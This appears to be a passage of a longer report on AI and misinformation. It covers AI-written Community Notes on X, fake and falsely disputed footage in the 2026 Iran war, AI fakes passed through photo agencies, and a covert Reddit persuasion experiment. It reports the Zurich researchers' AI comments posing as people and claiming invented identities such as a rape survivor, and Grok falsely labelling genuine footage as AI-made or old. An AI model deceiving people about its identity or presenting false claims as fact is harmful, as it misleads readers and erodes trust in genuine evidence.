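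Raters who approved of AI notes praised the sources more often than those who approved of human notes. The complaint that the post had needed no note appeared in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of critical ratings of human ones. Raters often made this complaint when the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

### Why a larger count points the other way

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all 423,915 notes written from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes, about twice the 8.9% rate for human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes were successful, compared with 68.5% of the human notes.

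The choice of posts probably explains much of the conflict with Li and Bakker. AI writers work only on posts that somebody has already questioned, while people can write notes on any post. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes had a success rate of 18.0%, twice the rate for human notes in general. R Street's human total also includes the 17.6% of notes that argue a post is not misleading, which X never displays. Without them, the human rate rises to about 11%. Some of the remaining gap may well come from better writing, but a count like this can't separate that from a better choice of posts.

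R Street found no clear difference in speed, with a median time from submission to verdict of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. AI notes used volunteers' time more efficiently, taking 304 ratings for each displayed note against 908 for human notes. But half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that no note was needed, and R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on such ratings.

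### Drafts that volunteers help to revise

In February 2026 X added a hybrid, the collaborative note. A contributor with a good record flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and others rate it and suggest changes. Grok can then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

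Grok adopted 37.7% of people's suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. It also rarely adopted suggestions that objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, which made up about 5% of the total. The final versions of the notes scored significantly higher than the first drafts, although individual notes often got worse before they got better. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim led to some of the largest gains.

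Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. If the 1.8% counts every version of a note separately, the rate per post could be higher, but not much above 3%. De and colleagues point to a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one, and only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. Some of the gap may be because collaborative notes were written on harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind.

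### The accounts that X runs itself

Around the start of October 2026, Miller and colleagues published a description of the Community Writer, an AI writer built by X and the largest on the platform. Until then, outsiders knew that a few AI accounts wrote most of the displayed notes, but not who operated them. DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six accounts running the Community Writer had written 55% of all notes rated helpful in September, and more than 90% of all notes from AI writers.

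The Community Writer has more stages than Li and Bakker's program. One model first predicts which flagged posts will probably get a helpful note, and drops 83% of the posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on Community Notes data, then research each remaining post and draft up to three notes each. Several filters check the best drafts, including one that predicts whether raters will approve and one that compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note that seems to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings.

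Miller and colleagues give counts for 2–29 June 2026. The Community Writer produced drafts for 239,850 posts, submitted notes on 40,050 and had notes rated helpful on 3,637. (A post that went back through the process for a retry or a revision can count more than once.) The yield is therefore

3,637 / 239,850 ≈ 1.5%,

or one post in 66. The filters removed five drafts in six, and raters approved 9.1% of what was left. That second figure is about the same as the human average, and DiResta and her co-authors note that some prolific human writers do better.

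Volunteers never see the rejected drafts, so a low yield from drafts adds nothing to their work, but submitted notes do. X's accounts submitted about 1,430 notes a day in June, of which about 1,300 never reached the public. Yet these accounts received only 22% of all ratings while producing 52% of the helpful notes, partly because the program deletes its weak notes early.

### Whether this is still a crowd

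Miller and colleagues argue that Community Notes is still crowd scrutiny when AI writes the notes. Users choose the posts by requesting notes, human raters decide which notes appear, and the Community Writer uses the same public interface as any outsider, under the same quotas. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts. The tool also adds corrections that might not otherwise exist, since 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had no note proposed by a human. CJR found AI drafts that described Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, but raters had kept them off the site.

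However, X has advantages over outsiders even though both follow the same rules. Drafting notes for 240,000 posts takes a lot of computing, and X runs its own models on its own systems. Many corrections depend on other posts on X, which the company's engineers can search for free but outsiders must pay to access. DiResta (2026) describes facing this problem in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. State and local government websites also often blocked her program, so it had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published.

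X also has more influence over which posts get drafts than the phrase "users request notes" suggests, because its model decides which posts on a very long list of requests are worth one. That model learns from which posts received helpful notes in the past. The quota likewise steers every AI writer toward posts likely to get helpful notes, because a note that raters reject, or leave undecided after ten ratings, lowers the writer's allowance. AI writers therefore have little incentive to draft notes on posts where the two camps always disagree, which include some of the falsehoods that matter most. DiResta describes the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, in which influential accounts, including that of X's owner, Elon Musk, spread claims that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claims. People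 and AI programs both submitted notes, but none passed.

This does not show that X favours one side. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were displayed, compared with 5.7% of human ones, which suggests that neutral wording helps. An earlier study of the request system, *Request a Note* (2025), found that posts from right-leaning accounts had 11.4% higher odds of receiving a note than posts from left-leaning ones. Its data mostly concern human writers, and the gap could as easily reflect differences in how often each side posts falsehoods as differences in how closely each is scrutinised. For the Community Writer, Miller and colleagues break results down by topic but not by the politics of the accounts it corrects. Others could do so with X's public data, which would test balance better than relying on the company's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

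Miller and colleagues also describe AI writing as an addition to human work, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. They report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the later total, everyone else wrote about 84 helpful notes (45% of 186) for every 100 written before AI writers arrived. The periods do not match exactly, and the 84 includes notes from other companies' and researchers' programs. Still, helpful human notes seem to have become less common. This may not be because people proposed fewer notes, since R Street found the number of human proposals fairly stable until March 2026. An AI note that arrives first may collect the ratings and leave a later human note with nothing to add. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time,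 not counting notes it had deleted.

That could reduce the supply of volunteers. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note is displayed are much more likely to write another. He also argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing notes to selecting them. Miller and colleagues' figures support this, since 54% of the notes left waiting in June had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. More drafts cannot fix that shortage of ratings, but fewer and better ones might, which is presumably why X put so much work into its filters.

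The case for calling Community Notes a crowd now rests on its raters. They can still reject any note X's software proposes, a power newspaper readers don't have over what a paper prints. But raters can approve only notes that have been written, and X's software now writes most of the ones that are displayed. If X changed the software or switched it off, more than half of the displayed corrections could disappear at once.

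### AI-made pictures and video

Little of this evidence is specific to AI-generated deception. R Street found that AI writers labelled 39.4% of their notes as being about manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers, and took this as a sign that AI is naturally good at detecting altered images. The label records only the writer's opinion, and it covers both ordinary editing and AI generation. AI writers also used most of the other labels more often than people did, so the gap may partly reflect a general tendency to apply more labels.

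Li and Bakker's ratings provide a better test, with less favorable results. Their program had its clearest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. During the research stage, Grok could interpret videos posted on X, but the program had no reverse image search and could not read the invisible watermarks that some image generators add. Li and Bakker suggest adding such tools.

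The Community Writer can search for images and view video on X, and one of its filters compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited source. If a note says that a picture is old, the source must show the same picture. This is a sensible check for miscaptioned photographs, which have an original somewhere, but an AI-made picture has no original to find. Unless the picture contains a visible flaw, a program that works from public sources may have to wait until somebody else exposes it. The program can then probably spread the correction faster than volunteers could.

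Notes from the Community Writer's largest feed typically respond to posts that are already about three hours old, and notes in R Street's data took about six more hours to get a verdict. Adding these medians gives a rough delay of nine hours from post to warning, compared with the 17 hours estimated earlier for AI-made videos. That would be a real improvement, but a post usually gets most of its attention in less than nine hours.

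An AI writer can also cast doubt on genuine footage. In October 2025 the broadcaster MSNBC posted video of large crowds in Boston at the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the most active in the programme, proposed a note saying that the footage dated from 2017. The BBC and the rating service NewsGuard both confirmed that this was wrong. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and other people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually proposed a correction that included a screenshot of its mistake.

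## Fake and real footage in the 2026 Iran war

The mistaken note about the Boston protests never got past the draft stage, but during the Iran war, false accusations against real footage reached millions of people, as did many fakes. The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The US and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, but American forces struck again in late May, according to AFP captions at Getty Images (2026). Amateur investigators, professional fact-checkers and news desks all had to judge the same pictures, often within hours.

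By 1 April AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the war. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that between a fifth and a quarter of them, or roughly 100 to 125, involved AI. Older kinds of deception, such as recycled footage, presumably account for most of the others, as they do on Community Notes. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The two figures can't be compared because AFP counted articles and the Times counted fakes, and both leave out anything that went undetected.

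Some of these fakes spread widely before anyone corrected them. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing had 10 million views and no Community Note after 20 hours. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst based in Israel, complained about this on X. A note appeared a few hours later, by which time the video had passed 12 million views. The note took longer than the 17 hours estimated earlier for a typical AI video, even though people in Dubai could see that the building was still standing.

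### How an open-source investigation works

Open-source investigators follow steps that other people can repeat. They usually start by looking for the earliest copy of a picture or video. They run the picture, or a still from the video, through a reverse image search such as Google's or TinEye's, which finds matching pictures online. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), an article from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, gives examples of older images shared as scenes from the war. One viral explosion happened at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015. A photo of soldiers supposedly capturing Israeli towns was a Reuters picture of a Hezbollah exercise in 2023.

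The same search can expose an AI fake if someone posted it early enough. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) concerns a clip that an X account shared on 9 August as footage of Iran bombing Ben Gurion Airport. The clip predated a missile-related incident at the airport, so it could not show that incident, and it had visual inconsistencies that pointed to AI. In the shorter Israel–Iran war of June 2025, people shared an AI-made crater as proof of an Iranian strike, though an art account had posted it before the war, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because genuine new footage and newly generated fakes both lack one.

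Next, the investigator tries to establish where the camera was by matching buildings, skylines, road layouts and signs with maps, satellite images and older photographs. This is called geolocation. After a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 168 people, many of them children, a group of European broadcasters worked together to establish the location. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how satellite images placed the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which the journalists identified by their Farsi signs. Eyewitness videos then confirmed the area. The same kind of comparison can show that a video is false. PolitiFact compared a clip of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, supposedly sunk by Iran, with Associated Press photographs of the ship and found that the lines on the deck were in the wrong places.

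Once investigators know where a picture was taken, they can estimate the time of day from the shadows and compare the weather in the picture with weather reports. Advertisements and the state of buildings narrow down the date. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* describes a test in which this step went wrong, run by staff of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. They edited a photograph of a supermarket in Kut, Iraq, so that it looked intact, and added a time stamp of 15 October 2025. The building had burned down that July. Google's chatbot Gemini judged that the shadows and street activity fitted the stamp, and mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that.

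The investigator then compares the clip with satellite images and other people's footage. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ used pictures taken on 2 March by the satellite company Vantor to identify fresh damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and at a Saudi oil refinery. If a big event appears from only one angle, that is a reason for doubt. Had Iran sunk an aircraft carrier, for example, more than one camera would probably have recorded it.

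Contacting the source is the last resort, and often the best one. The person who filmed a clip may have the original file, or other shots from the same minute. Investigators also look at the account that posted the clip, since Hagin has seen accounts change identity with each new crisis. Reaching sources in Iran was very difficult because the authorities had cut internet connectivity to about 1% of its normal level, so the people closest to the strikes could rarely answer questions.

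A watermark can sometimes replace all this work. The Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag from Minab, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE checked it with Google's SynthID detector, which found the invisible mark that Google's generators add. If the detector had found no mark, the picture could still have been AI-generated.

### When a generated video matches the place

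Geolocation relies on the assumption that a clip is more likely to be real if someone can match it to a real place. This held because AI generators could not reproduce a real street accurately enough to pass the comparison. WITNESS staff wrote for the Reuters Institute that fully convincing fakes that could be geolocated were not yet a widespread threat, but that generators would probably overcome this limitation. In March 2026, WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, still thought that AI could not convincingly invent any event in any real location with full consistency.

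How much a matching location proves depends on how often fakes match too. An investigator who starts with some odds that a clip is genuine should multiply them by

P(match | genuine) / P(match | fake).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators can match 95% of genuine clips to a real place but only 2% of fakes. A match then multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 47.5. If generators improve until 60% of fakes match a real place, the multiplier falls to about 1.6, and hours spent matching shopfronts and rooflines produce little evidence.

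Checks on time and weather weaken in the same way, since a program that can render the right street can also render the right shadows. Corroboration from other footage of a strike weakens too, because it proves that the strike happened but not that a particular clip of it is real. The evidence that remains strong comes from outside the clip: a second camera that recorded the same people at the same moment, an original file, a witness, or a satellite image from the company that took it.

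People can also alter parts of real footage, and the location still matches because most of the picture is authentic. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a recording of a CCTV screen that showed an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Fact-checkers and forensic experts called it genuine after recognising the buildings and comparing the clip with verified footage, and one had worked out the exact coordinates of two strikes. AI-detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted disagreed. They pointed to blurring around parts of the frame, which can indicate that someone replaced part of a picture with generated material, and to motorcycles and pedestrians that the blast seemed to affect unnaturally.

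The question remains open. Both findings could be correct if someone altered a real recording, because the geolocators checked whether the place and event were real, and the detection specialists checked the pixels. Nobody disputes the strike itself, which other evidence documents well. WITNESS also cites Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran as a case where major newsrooms validated convincing fabricated footage of a real event.

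### The satellite images that disappeared

Early in the war, investigators lost access to much of the evidence that was hardest to fake. Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, began holding back high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases for two weeks instead of four days. Vantor stopped releasing images of American and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that no government had ordered this.

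The images had let outsiders check what armies and governments claimed about damage, including in countries that censor the press. With the delay, a claim about a strike could circulate for two weeks before anyone without privileged access could check it from above. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that the restrictions had significantly delayed verification and were harming reporting. Volunteers and newsrooms got their images from the same few companies, so the restrictions affected both.

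Fakes filled some of the gap. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, shared a supposed satellite picture of an American radar in Qatar destroyed by Iranian drones. Hagin showed that the picture was a Google Earth image altered with AI. Almost a million people had viewed the post. Accounts posing as open-source investigators also passed off AI-made satellite pictures as intelligence. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) suggests that social media users have become better at spotting flaws in celebrity photos and city scenes, but that satellite fakes are a newer kind of deception. Most people also have little idea what a damaged radar should look like from space.

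### SalamPix

News desks also received fakes through a channel they had good reason to trust. SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, supplied pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them to the German databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. Der Spiegel bought some from these databases. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and several public broadcasters among the other German customers affected. In the Netherlands, the national agency ANP carried SalamPix pictures and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published three.

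Nobody along this route examined each picture, because there were too many. ANP receives about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take about 167 hours, or a full shift for 21 people. Agencies therefore check a supplier once, before admitting it to the network, and treat what it sends afterwards as verified. German law supports this arrangement through agency privilege, a principle under which courts protect a publisher that relies on a recognised agency without repeating its checks, as long as the publisher has no concrete reason for doubt. If the agency withdraws a picture, the publisher must remove it quickly.

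The failure began with an Iranian photographer, who admitted to supplying images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work.

Other agencies noticed. A tip from the Belgian agency Belga raised doubts, after which ANP examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that the pictures weren't authentic. In early March it blocked the supplier and removed about 1,000 photos related to Iran. It also warned RTL, which took down its three pictures and explained publicly which ones they were and why. Der Spiegel then commissioned the forensics company Neuramancer to analyse five suspicious images:

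| Picture | Neuramancer's finding |
|---|---|
| Iranian aircraft carrier from the air | Probably AI-generated |
| Khamenei with his son Mojtaba | Probably AI-generated |
| Embassy building in Niger | Probably AI-generated |
| Explosion in Tehran | Traces of the AI tool Flux 2 |
| Iranian schoolgirls | No sign of AI |

One of the five pictures suspicious enough to test showed no sign of AI. ANP's block on SalamPix probably removed many genuine photographs along with the fakes, but this was reasonable once the supplier had become unreliable. dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago also blocked SalamPix, and some agencies sent customers "kill notices", or instructions to withdraw a picture.

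The deception lasted longer with some pictures than with others. The German broadcaster DW checked its own archive and found a SalamPix picture from January 2026 that supposedly showed Iranian security forces firing at protesters (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026, *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*). The gunman's shoes didn't match, his shadow was wrong and part of his hand was missing. That fake had been in circulation for about two months. DW also found deformed hands and a distorted face in a SalamPix picture of a protest in November 2022, which would make the delay more than three years. DW judged the older picture by visible flaws alone, so its conclusion is less certain than ANP's. It removed every SalamPix image it had published and added a correction to each article.

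Corrections came quickly once the agencies knew. RTL published its account two days after the first reports about ANP, and Der Spiegel followed shortly afterwards. A kill notice reaches every customer on an agency's list, and each customer can remove the picture from its own pages. Crowds have no equivalent, so Hagin could only complain about the Burj Khalifa video.

Kaptur concludes that the system worked, in that it caught and withdrew the fakes after publication. That seems generous, given that the system may have carried fakes since 2022. Anyone who zoomed in could have seen some of the flaws, such as lettering on a wall that belonged to no language. But the published accounts credit agencies with discovering the fakes and don't suggest that readers noticed first. Kaptur also cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, in which 23.6% of media outlets had published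 AI-generated content by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. These figures include only the accidents that the outlets know about. Some German magazines now ask agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for fakes, which would give the magazines even less reason to check for fakes themselves.

AI-generated material also reached the news by routes other than agencies. Israel's Channel 14 broadcast a video of Tehran crowds apparently chanting an affectionate nickname for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Forward, the Israeli fact-checking group FakeReporter found that AI had generated the chant.

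### Netanyahu's fingers

The crowd's best-known mistake in the war began with a press conference that Netanyahu gave on 12 March. Rumours of his death were already circulating, helped by his absence from a meeting the day before and by fabricated evidence. One AI video showed a man resembling him on a heap of rubble while a rescue worker vanished. University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video* describes a fabricated video of his death, which the Indian fact-checking site BOOM exposed with help from the university's detection software. In the war's first days, Netanyahu's own account had also published a video with AI-generated audio, in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. People therefore had some reason to wonder whether the press conference video was AI-generated too.

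A blurry still from the press conference seemed to show six fingers on Netanyahu's right hand. People on X reasoned that AI must have made the video and that he must therefore be dead. One such post received nearly five million views. But a sixth finger was no longer good evidence of AI, because newer generators had largely stopped producing extra fingers, and even an AI video would not have meant that he was dead.

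PolitiFact published a debunk on 13 March, the day after the press conference. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) shows how to reach the answer by searching for the earliest copy. The still on X carried the overlapping logos of several news channels, which nearly hid the logo of Israel's Government Press Office, which had posted the original on YouTube. At 34 seconds, Netanyahu points with both hands, and a crease in his right palm briefly casts a shadow that looks like a finger. The frames just before and after show five fingers.

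The correction was quick and right, and it made little difference. Grok told users that the hand had six fingers and called this a classic sign of AI. Netanyahu posted more videos, and for each one people found a new flaw:

| Video (March 2026) | Supposed sign of AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Café, 15 March | The cup stays full after a sip, and stains disappear | Heavy compression and a jump cut |
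| Talking to people outdoors, 16 March | A ring vanishes from his finger | Compression blur or dropped frames |
| With the US ambassador, 17 March | His ears differ from older pictures | No evidence beyond the comparison of images |
| Live broadcast, 19 March | A shirt cuff suddenly appears | His sleeve rose when he extended his arm |

Lead Stories' *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (2026) is the source for the last accusation. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a count of 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" across six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though some of these were presumably denials.

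Searching footage frame by frame was bound to turn up something suspicious. A one-minute video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If blur, shadow or compression makes one frame in 1,000 look wrong, a genuine video will contain about two such frames on average, and thousands of people searching it will find them. An odd frame is therefore weaker evidence of fakery than a flaw in a single photograph, and it becomes weaker still as more people search. A crowd that counts only the frames that look wrong will eventually call every video fake, including genuine ones.

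Hagin told BOOM that people started from a conclusion and searched for evidence that fitted it. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that they moved on to the next claim when one was disproved, without revising their view. Nobody on X had to withdraw anything, whereas editors who had printed the claim about six fingers would have owed their readers a correction.

Some systems meant to help also made mistakes. Grok labelled the café video a deepfake. Chowdhury reports that a Community Note labelled the outdoor video fake, citing the vanishing ring. If the public saw that note, it was the kind of mistake that CONVEX counts as a success. The OECD's incident monitor listed the café video as a suspected deepfake in an automated entry, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), which had an AI-written summary.

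### What experts made of the café video

Experts examined the café video several times, and their tools did not all agree. GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. BOOM sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams used software that looks for swapped faces, mismatched lips and inconsistent pixels, and detectors that check whether a person moves and looks around naturally. None of them found significant evidence of manipulation.

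Some individual tools had found inconsistent pixels around the coffee cup, which the teams attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the smooth skin and blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait mode. Northwestern University researchers V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione got mixed results from their own analysis. A detection tool favoured by conspiracy theorists rated the video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other public tools indicated the opposite.

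Tests of such detectors' general accuracy are discussed later, but here the teams could at least explain the flags, unlike the person who posted a screenshot of a percentage. The strongest evidence came from a second source, geolocation and dating, all of which supported the video. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. PolitiFact found the same beams and shelves in a video that a design studio had made there in September 2025. Sceptics had said that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but the Northwestern researchers read it as 2026.

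Hagin says he matches his standard of proof to the claim. It takes much less evidence to show that a random TikTok clip is AI-generated than to show the same of a video on an official government account. Netanyahu's earlier Farsi clip showed that footage on an official account could be altered. But anyone who believed the government had invented his trip to a real café also had to explain the café's pictures.

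### Borrowed forensics

Other people used technical-looking evidence to dispute real photographs. On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-linked Iranian student news agency. The Guardian and The Telegraph published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said that all of the pictures were very likely AI-generated. WITNESS researchers anlen and Alimardani (2026) reconstruct the dispute in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*.

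In image forensics, a heatmap colours the areas where software has found irregularities. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who works on media verification, said the heatmaps in this case did not pick out meaningful flaws. Detectors of AI-made pictures usually judge the whole image, and localised maps are more typical of older software that looks for retouching. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, thought AI had made the heatmaps. Their colour key read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense.

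Kouchari published the original and edited versions of his pictures side by side on Instagram. The same people stood in the same positions, and only the light and colour had changed. He wrote that he didn't expect proof to help. The post got 615 likes, and he later deleted it.

Another photographer, Hamid Vakili, had captured the same scene in the square seconds later from a different position, and anyone could have found both men's pictures in a commercial photo library all along. Comparing the two sets could settle whether a photo was real, which the agency's name could not, because Abaca had distributed both men's work as well as the SalamPix pictures.

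A second case began on 9 March, when The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would succeed his father. An X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called the picture fabricated and posted the results of error level analysis. This forensic method resaves a picture at a known compression level and maps how much each area changes, in the hope that edited areas will stand out. The journalist Craig Silverman found that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the photo, instead of the original. A screenshot adds its own compression, so the result could not show whether the picture was real.

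The account also posted a "normal map", a 3D graphics technique that turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns and cannot detect AI. Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The thread got more than 600,000 views. The Times replied that the analysis misrepresented how image compression works, but by then many people in Iranian diaspora communities had accepted the accusation.

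Both accusations looked like open-source investigations, with a method, an image and a finding, but neither was repeatable. Nobody could have reproduced the heatmaps, and anyone who repeated the second analysis on the original file would have been testing something else. Most readers have neither the knowledge nor the time to notice this. anlen and Alimardani argue that the heatmaps only needed to confirm what people who distrusted state-linked media already suspected.

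### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage that someone gains when realistic fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. A person with no AI skills can deny a real photograph by saying that AI could have made it, and investigators then have to prove otherwise.

The Minab school is the clearest example of real images being mistaken for fakes. Mahsa Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts had dismissed pictures of the victims as AI-made or old, saying that the lighting was too good or the scene looked staged. Fact-checkers later confirmed that the images were authentic. Grok told users that a real picture of the destruction came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. It repeated the mistake for hours and called the news reports a hoax.

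Some people doubted these pictures sincerely. Many opponents of the Iranian government had good reason to distrust its media, which had documented the victims of foreign strikes but not the thousands of protesters whom security forces killed in January. The liar's dividend can therefore go to someone other than the person who first raised the doubt. The Netanyahu case is unusual because the person in the footage wanted people to believe it. More often, the subject of the evidence has a motive to have it dismissed. In March, President Trump wrote that pictures of burning buildings and ships were AI-generated fake news. AI had generated pictures of a burning American carrier, but the war had also set real buildings on fire.

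Fakes of real events make those events easier to dismiss. The faked bloodied schoolbag referred to children who had really died, but it gave deniers a genuine example of fakery to point to. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a further category, pictures of real events that someone has altered with AI. These images are hard to classify simply as AI or not AI. Kouchari's edited versions are a milder case, since some ordinary photo filters contain AI tools that can confuse detection software even when the scene is unchanged.

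Fakes make more work for the people who document harm. Sam Dubberley, who leads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, says they have slowed his team down but have not changed how it works. Investigators who preserve evidence for possible trials must now show whether a picture is synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken. Gregory told BOOM that human rights groups have started sending real footage to WITNESS for validation in advance, because they expect someone to claim it is AI-generated.

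## The Reddit experiment: AI comments that readers did not spot

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum as if people had written them, and afterwards gave the moderators a list of the accounts. In the disputes over Iran war footage, investigators had to work out for themselves whether AI had made a picture. Because the Reddit comments are known to be AI-written, we can ask how many of them readers, moderators and Reddit's software caught.

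The forum, r/changemyview, has about 3.8 million subscribers. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's mind, even partly, the user awards it a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

### How the researchers produced the comments

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the experiment. In the generic version, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community version,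 a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style.

The models wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winner was harmless. The reply then went online after a random delay of at least ten minutes, so that it didn't arrive suspiciously fast.

The model's instructions for guessing personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

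The AI also claimed false identities, although a researcher had supposedly approved every comment. The moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an AI model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The model found a first-person claim to an identity, such as a job, a background or an experience, in 43% of them.

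The researchers counted how often each kind of comment won a delta:

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The human baseline includes every direct reply to a post, even careless ones, while each AI comment was chosen over 15 others before it was posted. Even so, the generic and personalised comments did better than about 98% of the forum's regular commenters. Personalising the comments made no measurable difference. The researchers also discarded 583 of their 1,061 posts because they had been deleted, and the remaining 478 may not be typical. A bigger problem is that a delta given to an AI posing as a rape survivor may reward the claimed experience more than the argument, and an honest human commenter cannot make up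 experiences.

A more recent experiment suggests that covert AI persuasion may be much weaker elsewhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that people were already using covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. People who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to change their minds, so they are probably easier to persuade.

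### What readers noticed

The draft paper reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. That includes the people who awarded deltas, who had presumably read the comments with some care. This is the researchers' own claim, and they do not explain how they looked for such concerns.

At least one reader, Logan MacGregor, did identify one of the accounts as a bot while taking part in the same discussions, he told the podcast Community Signal. MacGregor, who later became a moderator, suspected a foreign government's disinformation campaign, although the comments made little sense as one, and he did not report the account. He regretted this when he learned what it was.

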